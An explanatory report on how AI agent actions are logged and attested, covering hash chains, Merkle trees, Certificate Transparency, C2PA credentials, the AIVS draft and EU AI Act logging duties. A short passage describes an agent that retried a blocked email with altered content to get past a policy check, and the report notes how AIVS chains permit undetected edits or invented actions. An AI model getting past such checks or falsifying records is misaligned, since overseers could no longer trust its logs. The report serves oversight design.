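# Who sets the standards for logging and attesting AI agent actions

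## What an agent record contains and who can write a standard for it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. Agents send email, change code, spend money and hand work to other agents. Each action can leave a record, which is a log entry showing what happened, when, and on whose behalf. Engineers use these records to repair faults, and auditors, courts and regulators use them to determine who did what. Because a task often involves several companies' systems, a record from one system is of little use in another unless both follow an agreed format.

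Several groups are writing such formats, including open-source software projects, maintainers of the protocols that connect agents to tools, payment networks, internet engineers, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international and European standards bodies. Their work overlaps and in places competes. People disagree about whether the large firms whose products the standards would cover are also writing them, and about whether a shared format helps outsiders oversee agents or only makes weak records look official. Both disagreements depend on what a record contains and who decides that.

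### One email, four places to write it down

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a small manufacturer uses a chat window to ask an office agent to send the signed supply contract to the other party's lawyer. The agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that feeds it text and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

The software passes the request to the model, which returns a tool call, a structured request for a program to do something. In this case, the program searches the company's files. Once the contract comes back, the model issues another tool call, to send a message with the contract attached to an address outside the company. The company's settings require a person's consent for outside mail, so the software stops to ask for it in the chat window, and the employee clicks "yes". The software then requests authority to send from a permission server,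 which checks that this employee may send mail and may let this agent do so. The server returns an access token, a short-lived digital pass that works only for sending mail. The software gives the token and the message to the mail gateway, the machine that sends the company's outgoing mail, and the gateway delivers the message to the lawyer's mail server.

The model doesn't store a record of what it does, but whoever runs it can store its input and output text, along with the model's version. If the agent picked the wrong address, that record is the place to look for the reason, though a model's written-out reasoning is not a dependable account of what produced its answer. The record doesn't show whether the mail was sent.

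The surrounding software can record far more: the request, every tool call and its result, failed attempts, and the confirmation. It is also the only one of the four that handles the click.

The permission server can record the employee's account, the agent's identifier, what the token allowed and when it expired. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that this layer log more, including the instruction behind the action, the chain of delegation at the moment of the call, and the rule that allowed the call. In the example, the server never receives the message, so its log would be the same whatever the agent used the token to send.

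The gateway can record the sender, recipient, time, size and the receiving server's reply, and could add a fingerprint of the attachment. This record is the best evidence that the message went out, but it may not distinguish the agent from the employee. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and the rest let them borrow a person's credentials. When an agent borrows an employee's credentials, the gateway's log shows the employee as the sender.

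Suppose the address belonged to a competitor, and the employee insists that the chat window showed a different one. Only the operator of the software that prompted the employee has a record of the question. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly identical case, except that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent retried with altered content, and a person approved the second attempt. A log that holds only the final email would not show that the agent had worked around a block. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries there are. For example, someone who has only the gateway's log cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule "Outside mail needs a person's approval."

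Someone therefore has to join the four logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns building the logging to developers, and configuring and protecting it to the organisations that deploy agents. Where several agents work together, it assigns keeping the trails coherent to whoever operates the layer that coordinates them.

### Telemetry, audit records and attestations

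Telemetry is data that running software emits about itself, mainly for the people who operate it. An engineer who wants to know why mail is slow needs timings for a few thousand messages, but can do without some of them and delete them all after a few weeks. An audit record is an entry meant to let someone else establish later what was done, by whom and under what authority. Losing even one entry matters, because it may be the one in dispute. Apeiro's *Observability*, a page from an EU-funded cloud design project, makes the same distinction, stating that audit logs need long retention and guaranteed completeness. The project uses OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source telemetry framework, but found that it lacked delivery guarantees and agreed names for audit events.

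An older definition of what an audit record should contain comes from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces. It lists six things a record should establish. For the email, they would be the type of event (message sent), the time, the place (which gateway), the source (the agent's software), the outcome (the lawyer's server accepted it) and the identities involved. The list omits authority, which mattered less when the person at the keyboard was the one acting. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that existing audit logs and traces capture local actions well enough but cannot show what authority a person gave an agent, or where that authority went next. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) makes much the same criticism of current tools, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

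Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose records that carry the missing part. The user's side, the agent and the outside service each record their own conduct, and a shared identifier travels with every request so that an auditor can line the entries up afterwards. Fitted to the email, their sample record of an action would read roughly like this:

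```
trace_id:          trace-31
parent_id:         int-002   (the entry for the confirmation)
timestamp:         2026-11-30T10:02:41Z
actor:             agent, office-agent-4
on_behalf_of:      user, user-17
action:            api_call, mail.gateway, send_message
delegation_chain:  user-17, office-agent-4
authorization:     email.send, expires 10:30
```

This answers the question about authority, but it would not settle the dispute over the address, because the sample has no field for the recipient or the attachment. The gap is an example of the proposition about missing fields, though it may change, since Kühlewind and Birkholz call their field names placeholders.

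Whether a record is sufficient depends on who has to judge the case, so adding more fields does not always help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that an exhaustive trace can be unintelligible to the user, inaccessible to an outsider the action harmed, or useless to the body that could order a remedy.

An attestation is a signed statement, which others can check, that something is true or has happened. For example, the gateway might sign a statement that it accepted a message with this attachment for this address at 10:02:41. An audit record can contain attestations, but many do not. This matters in a dispute, because readers can rely on an unsigned entry only as far as they trust whoever stored it.

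### Fingerprints, signatures and chains

A hash function turns any file or message into a short string of fixed length, called its hash or fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two inputs that share one. A log can therefore hold the contract's fingerprint instead of the contract, and anyone who later produces the file can show that it is the one the agent sent. A bare fingerprint hides a long document well, but someone can uncover a short, guessable fact, such as an email address, by hashing a list of likely addresses and comparing the results.

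A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes the signature from the data's fingerprint and the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, signatures detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signer, and give the recipient evidence to show a third party. Engineers call this last property non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot easily deny the signature later. It covers only the use of the key, so if the agent's software signs an entry reading "the employee confirmed", the signature establishes that the software made that statement. Evidence that the employee confirmed would need a signature from a key that the employee controls.

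In a hash chain, every entry contains the fingerprint of the one before. Here is the email as a chain of three, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters (the common SHA-256 function gives 64):

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11, user-17 asks for the contract to go to the lawyer | none | 7d1f |
| 2 | 10:02:38, user-17 confirms the address lawyer@firm.example | 7d1f | b20c |
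| 3 | 10:02:41, gateway accepts the message, attachment 91ae | b20c | e45a |

If someone later swaps the address in entry 2, that entry's fingerprint changes to, say, 03f9, while entry 3 still holds b20c, and the mismatch gives the edit away. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, states the rule as a formula:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS is a fixed way of laying out a record's fields, so that two programs hashing the same record get the same result. "Hex" is a way of writing that result in letters and digits.

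Whoever controls the whole file can still change entry 2, recompute everything after it, and present a chain that checks out. They can also delete entry 3 and leave a valid chain of two. The usual defence is to store the latest fingerprint where the log's keeper cannot alter it. A transparency log offers this as a service. It is an append-only log, generally built on a tree of fingerprints called a Merkle tree, and it returns a receipt proving that an entry is in it.

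Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Delay does not seem to be what keeps people at the lowest level. In a test of the group's own tool, intercepting a tool call, checking it against policy and writing a signed, chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model itself takes seconds.

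Remote attestation provides evidence about the machine that writes the record. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes a device, called the attester, that produces evidence about its own state. A verifier compares that evidence with known good values, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. To produce the evidence, code that is hard to alter measures the program that starts the operating system before that program runs, and that program then measures the operating system. An auditor could learn from this evidence that the gateway was running unmodified mail software when it logged the contract. The auditor would learn less about the agent from the same kind of evidence, because identical software and an identical model can act differently on different text, and sometimes on the same text.

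All of these methods protect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since they were written. Completeness, meaning that every event that should have been recorded was recorded, is harder to ensure. If the agent's software sends a second copy of the contract elsewhere and writes no entry, the chain still verifies. Comparison with someone else's log can expose the gap, because the gateway's log lists two messages and the agent's log lists only one. Kühlewind and Birkholz want separate parties to keep records for this reason, but they concede that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

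### Who writes standards

ISO and IEC publish joint international standards on information technology. National standards institutes send experts to the committees that draft these standards, and the institutes vote on the drafts. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from outside that group, are against. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts, also vote by country, but larger countries' votes count for more.

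The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, has no members and takes no formal votes. Individuals argue on mailing lists and in meetings until a working group's chairs judge that there is rough consensus, and a steering group then approves the text. Not every approved text is a standard. The remote attestation document went through public review, consensus and steering-group approval, but its status is informational. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless renewed. The proposals by Kühlewind (Ericsson) and Birkholz (the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT), and by Sharif (the company CyberSecAI), are individual drafts of this sort. Sharif's is labelled "Standards Track", which is the status the author hopes it will get. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) also works by consensus and public review, but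 its members are organisations that pay dues.

Foundations such as the Linux Foundation collect dues from companies and give software projects a legal home. A project's maintainers, many of whom work for those same companies, usually make the technical decisions. Industry coalitions write specifications under their own membership rules. C2PA, for example, has a format that attaches signed data about origin to media files. At NIST, government staff write the text, publish drafts for comment and decide what to change. A single firm can publish a format without following any procedure and let others copy it.

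### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

None of these documents is binding on its own, but in the European Union legislation can give a standard legal effect. A law sets a general requirement, such as the AI Act's rule that makers of high-risk systems must enable automatic logging, and standards bodies fill in the detail. Once the EU cites the resulting standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A firm may take another approach, but must then show that it complies. Sharif's draft includes a table matching its fields to the AI Act's articles, which may help engineers but doesn't create this presumption.

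Governments also set requirements for their suppliers through the conditions they attach to purchases. FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for federal use, turns controls from NIST's catalogue into conditions of sale. The six-part content rule applies to all three of its classes of service. The class with the most controls adds non-repudiation for a person "or process acting on behalf of an individual", wording that fits an AI agent well. FedRAMP specifies that this must cover the approval and sending of data, and NIST's guidance, in the copy kept by Open Security Architecture, gives sending an email as an example. FedRAMP does not include the catalogue's optional control for a standardised format across the whole audit trail in any of the three classes, so a supplier to the US government must keep the records but may choose its own format.

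Private contracts work similarly. Shops follow the payment card industry's security standard, which includes logging rules, because their agreements with banks and card networks require it.

A firm with enough market power can set a standard even if no law or contract requires anyone to use it. If most customers already use the firm's format, rivals have to read and write it or lose the business, and the firm can later ask a formal body to approve it. Microsoft did this with its file format for Office documents. An international standard was useful because some governments had begun to ask for open formats in the software they bought. The draft, ISO/IEC 29500, failed its ballot of national bodies in September 2007. After a meeting to resolve comments, those bodies had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that the draft then passed, with 75% of participating members in favour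 and 14% of all votes against.

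## Public certificate logs and content credentials, 2013 to 2026

The people drafting formats for agent records borrow heavily from two older systems that rely on fingerprints and signatures. Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, publishes the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites in public logs, and major browsers reject certificates that come without a log's receipt. Content credentials, which the C2PA coalition has developed since 2021, attach a signed history to pictures, videos and other files, but social media platforms have often discarded them on upload.

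### A public log for website certificates

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the bank's domain name. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can technically sign a certificate for any domain. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can therefore give an impostor a certificate in the bank's name, and the bank might never find out.

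*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed publishing every certificate in public logs. The certificate authority sends each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed receipt, which the website shows to browsers along with the certificate. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs make it hard to use a false certificate in secret, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

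A log's operator might also cheat by dropping an entry or showing different lists to different people. To address this, the log stores the certificates in a Merkle tree.

### The Merkle tree and its two proofs

To confirm that an old entry belongs to a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute every entry after it. A Merkle tree cuts this work sharply. The log's software takes the fingerprint of each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains, called the root. The rules are:

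```
fingerprint of an entry = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
fingerprint of a pair   = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)
```

The sign || means that the pieces are joined end to end. The byte at the front differs for entries and pairs, so nobody can pass off a joined pair of fingerprints as an entry. In a log with seven entries, the tree looks like this, with letters standing for fingerprints:

```
                    root
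              /              \
             k                l
          /     \          /     \
         g       h        i       j
        / \     / \      / \      |
       a   b   c   d    e   f     |
       |   |   |   |    |   |     |
entry  1   2   3   4    5   6     7
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. An auditor who holds the root and a copy of entry 4 gets fingerprints c, g and l from the log. The auditor computes d from the entry, combines c and d to get h, then g and h to get k, then k and l to get the root. If the result matches the auditor's copy of the root, entry 4 is in the log. Doubling the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 of them (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes.

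A consistency proof shows that the log's operator has only added entries since an earlier date. If the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, that root was k. The log supplies l, and the auditor combines it with k. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the auditor instead saved the root when the log had three entries, that root was the fingerprint of g and c, so the log supplies c, d, g and l. The auditor rebuilds the old root from g and c, and the new root from all four. An operator who had altered one of the first three entries could not find fingerprints that fit both roots.

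People can also detect that a log operator gave them different trees by comparing the signed roots they received. The receipt a certificate authority gets when it submits a certificate is weaker than an inclusion proof, because it is only the operator's signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. If the operator doesn't add it in time, the receipt is evidence of the broken promise.

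### Browser makers as enforcers

Pressure from browser makers gave certificate authorities a reason to publish their own mistakes. Laurie and colleagues wrote that browsers "MUST reject" a certificate without a valid receipt, but the IETF published their document as an experiment rather than a standard, and nobody had to obey it. Google's Chrome began to require receipts for one premium class of certificate in 2015 and for all newly issued public certificates in 2018, and Apple adopted a similar rule later that year. After that, if an authority failed to log a certificate, many visitors could not open the customer's website without a warning. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Stradling, 2021) still stated that browsers would eventually refuse such certificates.

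In September 2015 Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested, issued by an authority that Symantec owned. The certificate had been logged because Chrome already required receipts for certificates of its class.

Certificate Transparency comes close to completeness in this way, which hash chains and signatures cannot achieve alone. Unlogged certificates may exist, but a certificate has no effect until a browser accepts it. Most agent actions pass no such checkpoint. In the email example, the lawyer's mail server accepts the contract whether or not anyone has logged the agent's tool call. A log of agent actions would need services such as mail providers, banks or shops to reject actions without a receipt, as browsers reject unlogged certificates. It would also need readers with a reason to search it, as domain owners have with certificate logs. It could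 not simply be public, because much of what agents handle is confidential.

The case also complicates the complaint that incumbents write their own rules. The specification's three authors all worked at Google, which makes Chrome. A firm without a popular browser could have written the same document, but with far less effect on certificate authorities.

### Inside a content credential

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) focuses instead on where a picture or video came from and what has happened to it since. *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the coalition's specification, sets out a format whose basic unit is the manifest, a signed package of statements about one file.

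Suppose the manufacturer's office agent uses an image generator to make a picture for a brochure. The generator first writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file. One of them lists the actions that produced it, and in simplified form might read:

```
action:             c2pa.created
when:               2026-11-30T09:40:12Z
softwareAgent:      ExampleImage 3.5
digitalSourceType:  trainedAlgorithmicMedia
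```

The last field marks the picture as the output of an AI model, using a term from a vocabulary maintained by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. The field "softwareAgent" can name any program, including an ordinary photo editor, so it does not imply that an AI agent was involved.

Another assertion, the hard binding, holds a fingerprint of the file, excluding the bytes the manifest will occupy. The generator then lists the assertions in a claim, with a fingerprint of each, and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature form the manifest, which the generator usually embeds in the file. If a designer later crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest with a new binding and a reference to the first, so the earlier history stays with the file.

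Software that checks the picture recomputes these fingerprints and verifies the signature. Altering the image breaks the binding, and altering an assertion breaks its match with the claim. Neither check shows whether the signer is trustworthy, since anyone can create a key. C2PA handles this much as browsers do, with a list of certificate authorities. It uses the same general type of certificate as websites, consistent with its stated design goal of preferring existing technology (C2PA, 2025). A manifest is valid if its signature and fingerprints check out, and trusted if the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on an accepted list. Checking software must include C2PA's own list and may add others, and users can add signers they know. If a small newspaper signed its photographs with a certificate from outside C2PA's list, its manifests would be valid, but software that relied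 on that list alone would not class them as trusted.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes an optional manifest assertion that names the AI model and indicates how far a person was involved, with values such as "prompt_guided". Software can also record the prompt, reference images and model settings as inputs, or mark the rectangular area of a photograph where a model removed a tree. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and advises getting consent from whoever wrote them.

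Even a trusted manifest can contain false statements. Under the coalition's principles, the specification does not rate provenance data as "good" or "bad". A successful check means only that the data belong to the file, have the right form and have not changed since someone signed them, so the viewer has to decide whether to believe the signer.

### Who steers C2PA

According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019 to promote provenance data. In February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image verification company Truepic founded C2PA, which writes the specification for content credentials, as a project under the Linux Foundation. The first full version came out in January 2022.

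The steering committee has since grown to include the largest AI and platform companies. According to C2PA's announcements, Sony joined in 2022, the advertising group Publicis in 2023, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon in 2024, and TikTok in July 2026. Several of these companies both make AI generators and run platforms where the output circulates, so they could fix most of the problems that testers have found. By its own count, C2PA (2026) had more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of content credentials, but this figure does not show how often those applications write a credential or how many people see one.

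In late 2025 the coalition launched a conformance programme, which it presented as a way to ensure that products showing the credential badge handle the data accurately. The programme covers software that writes credentials, software that checks them, and the certificate authorities that supply signing certificates. Makers submit products for assessment against the specification and a set of security requirements, such as how they guard signing keys. Software that writes credentials has to pass before its maker can get a new signing certificate from an authority on the trust list. This gives the coalition some power over which of its members' competitors can produce trusted credentials.

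C2PA has also sought approval from ISO, as project 22144. The coalition's July 2026 guide calls the specification an "international standard", but its references cite the coalition's own version 2.4 and no ISO edition, so the phrase is poor evidence that ISO has published the standard.

### Whether credentials reach viewers

A credential helps a viewer only if it survives the upload and the platform shows it. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of both. In October 2025 the newspaper generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file carried a credential with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". It posted the video on eight large platforms using the default settings.

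None of the eight platforms tested kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube showed any notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared in a description that viewers had to open. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time. Google replied that adoption would take time. The newspaper also found that the version of Sora for software developers added no credential.

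One clip from one generator cannot show how often platforms lose credentials. Still, the failure of all eight platforms to keep them is hard to attribute to chance, particularly since TikTok and LinkedIn had said the year before that they would use credentials to label AI video. Platforms commonly re-encode uploads, which changes the file's bytes and breaks the hard binding even if nobody means to hide anything. This may partly explain the result. C2PA addresses the problem with a soft binding, which is either an invisible watermark or a looser fingerprint that still matches after re-encoding. Software can use it to find a stored copy of the manifest, if someone has kept one and the platform checks for it.

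Evidence from 2026 is thinner. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, was concerned by reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently even to output from its own AI tools, only some of which was properly labeled. The Board found that Meta's standard AI label for video depended on users declaring the content themselves or on staff escalating a case. Because the Board relied on reports rather than a count, its statement does not establish whether platforms have improved since the Washington Post's test. It does suggest that a company can sit on C2PA's steering committee without applying the standard consistently.

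### How the AI Act's marking duties bear on C2PA

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May noted that providers' timetable for marking depended on the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that was still awaiting adoption when the Code of Practice came out.

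The Code is a voluntary way for providers to meet the duty. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that independent experts drew it up, and that signatories promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a tool for detecting them. Most content needs at least two layers of marking (signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark), so one may survive if the other fails. DLA Piper (2026) explains that, according to the Code, no single technique can yet meet all the legal requirements for content that may spread online.

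The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC concluded that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata. IPTC has an interest in that conclusion because C2PA uses its vocabulary. Another format could in principle record the same facts with a signature and a timestamp, but a provider that wants to comply soon has little reason to invent one. The Code therefore makes an industry coalition's format the obvious choice without giving it the legal standing of a harmonised standard.

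The marking duty applies to companies that provide AI systems, and a separate duty to label deepfakes applies to the people and firms that deploy them. Neither requires a platform that only hosts a video to keep its metadata, so a provider could comply fully and every credential could still be lost, as in the Washington Post's test. A California law signed in October 2025 targets this gap by requiring large platforms to make such information "conspicuously available".

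Signed metadata can also reveal too much. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, objected that the Code's second draft addressed privacy for watermarks and for fingerprinting or logging, but not for signed metadata, which most providers would use. It argued that a general reference to EU data protection law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in such metadata. The problem would be worse in an agent's record, which may need to contain the instruction, the recipient and the employee's name.

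Text is hard to mark. Freshfields reports that the final Code accepts a single layer of marking for free-form text, on the ground that such text cannot carry metadata, and requires a watermark once the text exceeds 200 tokens (words or parts of words). C2PA's version 2.3 includes a method for hiding a manifest in plain text, but a partial copy of the text has an incomplete or invalid manifest. An agent's emails would therefore lose their credentials easily, because people quote and forward them in pieces.

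### What a file's history leaves out

Someone who opens the brochure picture a year later can learn from its credential that a model generated it, which program made it and when, and who signed the claim. The standard fields would not show which employee asked for the picture, whether the agent was allowed to use the generator, how many versions it discarded, or who it sent the result to. C2PA defines an action as an operation on a file, such as creating it or applying a filter. Searching a customer database or paying an invoice does not fit that definition, and a blocked attempt to send an email leaves no file to attach a manifest to.

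C2PA designed content credentials for voluntary use, and its specification encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain data go into a manifest. Later editors may also remove assertions from earlier manifests if the new claim declares the removal. These choices can protect a photographer who would be in danger if a picture's location became known, but they are wrong for an audit because the party being audited should not decide what to leave out.

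### AIVS and the manifest for agent sessions

Some proposals apply the idea of a portable signed package to a session of agent actions instead of a file. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), short for Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, is one of the most explicit. Despite its name, it is an individual Internet-Draft, which Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI wrote in March 2026. Stone presents it as C2PA's chain of manifests applied to agent actions, and its hash chain as a simpler, linear version of Certificate Transparency's tree.

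An AIVS bundle is a compressed archive that a company could email to an auditor. It contains a log with one row per action, a short manifest describing the session, a signature, the signer's public key, and a script that checks the chain. Each row of the log includes the tool's name, the inputs, the outputs, the cost and the time. The auditor needs no network connection and no software other than Python.

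The software computes a row's fingerprint from seven values joined by colons: the row's number, the session's identifier, the kind of action, the tool, the cost, the time, and the fingerprint of the row before. The inputs and outputs are not among them. For the email that sent the contract, the text to be fingerprinted would look roughly like this:

```
3:sess-31:tool_call:mail.send:0:1796032961.0:b20c
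```

The recipient's address is an input, so the fingerprint doesn't cover it. After a dispute began, the company could replace a competitor's address with the lawyer's, and the script would still report an intact chain. Stone claims that a change to any field is detectable, but under the draft's own rule this is true only of those seven values. The draft acknowledges that the fingerprint omits outputs when it explains why software may shorten them without affecting the chain. Adding a fingerprint of the inputs and outputs to each row would easily fix the flaw. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* avoids it by hashing the entire previous record.

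Stone acknowledges several other limits that would remain after that repair. An agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain, the timestamps are self-reported, and the bundle offers no independent evidence of who owns the key. The draft lists completeness among the things a bundle proves, but the term there means only that nobody has inserted or deleted rows in the chain, not that the software recorded every action. The party being audited also supplies the checking script, so a careful auditor would run a separate copy.

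AIVS has no counterpart to C2PA's trust list, and no party acts as a browser would by refusing actions that lack a bundle. Stone suggests trusted timestamps from an outside service and allows companies to register bundles in a transparency log, but neither is mandatory, and even the signature is optional. A company could assemble a bundle after a dispute had begun, using a new key and timestamps of its choosing, and the script would accept it.

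## Researchers and the EU AI Act ask for agent logs, 2023 to 2026

Researchers were asking for records of agents' actions more than two years before Stone drafted AIVS. Over the same period, the EU adopted the AI Act, which requires automatic logging for a limited class of AI systems, including some agents. The Act doesn't specify what a log entry should look like. Two standards are supposed to do that, but both were still drafts in June 2026.

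### Proposals from researchers

In December 2023 Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which makes recommendations to the companies that build agents, the companies that deploy them, and users. One recommendation is an action ledger, a list of the agent's actions that the user can read. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents, write that a ledger lets the user audit the agent without the delay of approving every step. But it helps only after the agent has acted, so an employee who reads in the ledger that the agent emailed a contract to a competitor cannot recall the email.

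Shavit and colleagues also suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier linked to information about the person it works for. Because this could let others monitor what people use AI for, they favoured keeping identifiers optional and allowing anonymity in many settings. In high-stakes settings, such as financial transactions, the other party could refuse to deal with an agent that did not identify itself.

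*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, focuses more on outsiders, who may need to know where agents are used, for what purpose and by whom. The paper assesses three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In the email example, an identifier would show the lawyer's mail server that an agent had sent the message, monitoring might flag the unfamiliar address before the message was sent, and the log would let an investigator review the agent's inputs and outputs.

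Most of this work would fall to the company that deploys the agent. Because some people run agents on their own machines, the paper also considers what companies that rent out computing power or supply tools could do. It acknowledges that the measures could harm privacy and concentrate power. A log detailed enough for an investigation exposes the user's affairs to whoever keeps it, and if a few large suppliers have to watch everyone's agents, they gain influence over all those agents. The paper compares more and less intrusive versions of each measure but leaves to further work how to balance their usefulness against these risks.

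*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, focuses on shared systems outside the agent rather than on individual companies. These systems would attribute actions to agents or the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm, for instance through incident reports and ways to undo an action. The worry about power remains, because somebody has to run these systems. The operator of a register of agent identities, for example, could see who was on it and refuse entry.

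By 2026 the demand for agent logs had wide support. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including Chan and staff of several leading AI companies, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Under its auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results, and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. It also recommends that developers give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them, and that deployers make any tampering evident and set up alerts.

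Keeping the trails of several agents coherent may be the hardest duty to carry out, because it extends across company boundaries. A firm that coordinates agents from three suppliers cannot make them all log in the same way, and the principle gives it no means to do so. Google's approach, which Bengio and colleagues describe, adds the complication that detailed logs are a target for attackers, because they may contain users' inputs and sensitive parameters.

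Bengio and colleagues believe that regulators are converging on a baseline of automatic, tamper-evident logs comprehensive enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. Some of their examples fit this description. China's national emergency response centre for computer security called for a "complete operational log audit mechanism" for open-source agents such as OpenClaw. The AI Act, which they consider the most explicit case, fits less well because its article on logging requires automatic recording but does not mention tampering or chains of decisions.

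### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I). It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or parts of policing (Annex III). In the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

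Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act service desk, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and that help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists specific contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

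Article 19, as activemind.legal reproduces it, requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places a matching duty on deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, so a provider that runs the agent on its own servers would keep most of them, and a customer that runs the software in-house would keep its own. Neither duty covers a record that both lack control over, such as an outside mail company's delivery log.

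Six months can be short for a dispute. If an agent rejected a job applicant in January and the applicant sued in September, both companies might already have deleted the log entry. They would be in breach only if the system's purpose, or another law, required a longer period.

These articles do not specify a log format or, outside biometrics, a list of fields. They do not require a hash chain or a signature, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirement may cover some protection of logs. They also do not require a record of who authorised an action, so a high-risk agent's log could be lawful without showing whether a person approved the address on an outgoing message. Several Internet-Drafts cite Article 12 and propose their own fields to fill the gap.

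A 2026 amendment to the Act allows bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain information in a "machine-readable format" through the market surveillance authority. A spreadsheet and a signed chain of records could both qualify, so a body that investigated ten providers might receive ten different layouts.

### When a general-purpose agent falls outside

The manufacturer's office agent searches files and sends contracts. Neither use is on the Act's list, so none of these logging duties applies to it. If the personnel department asks the same agent, unchanged, to rank job applicants, that use is high-risk.

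It is less clear who then has to meet the duties. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines its purpose, and so may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. A manufacturer using such an agent would then have to ensure that the agent could log the right events, even though another company built it and may hold the logs.

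The vendor cannot always pass the duty on this way. Freshfields reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The intended purpose also depends on instructions, advertising and technical documents. A vendor that advertised its office agent as a recruitment tool but prohibited recruitment in the small print would probably still be the provider of a high-risk system.

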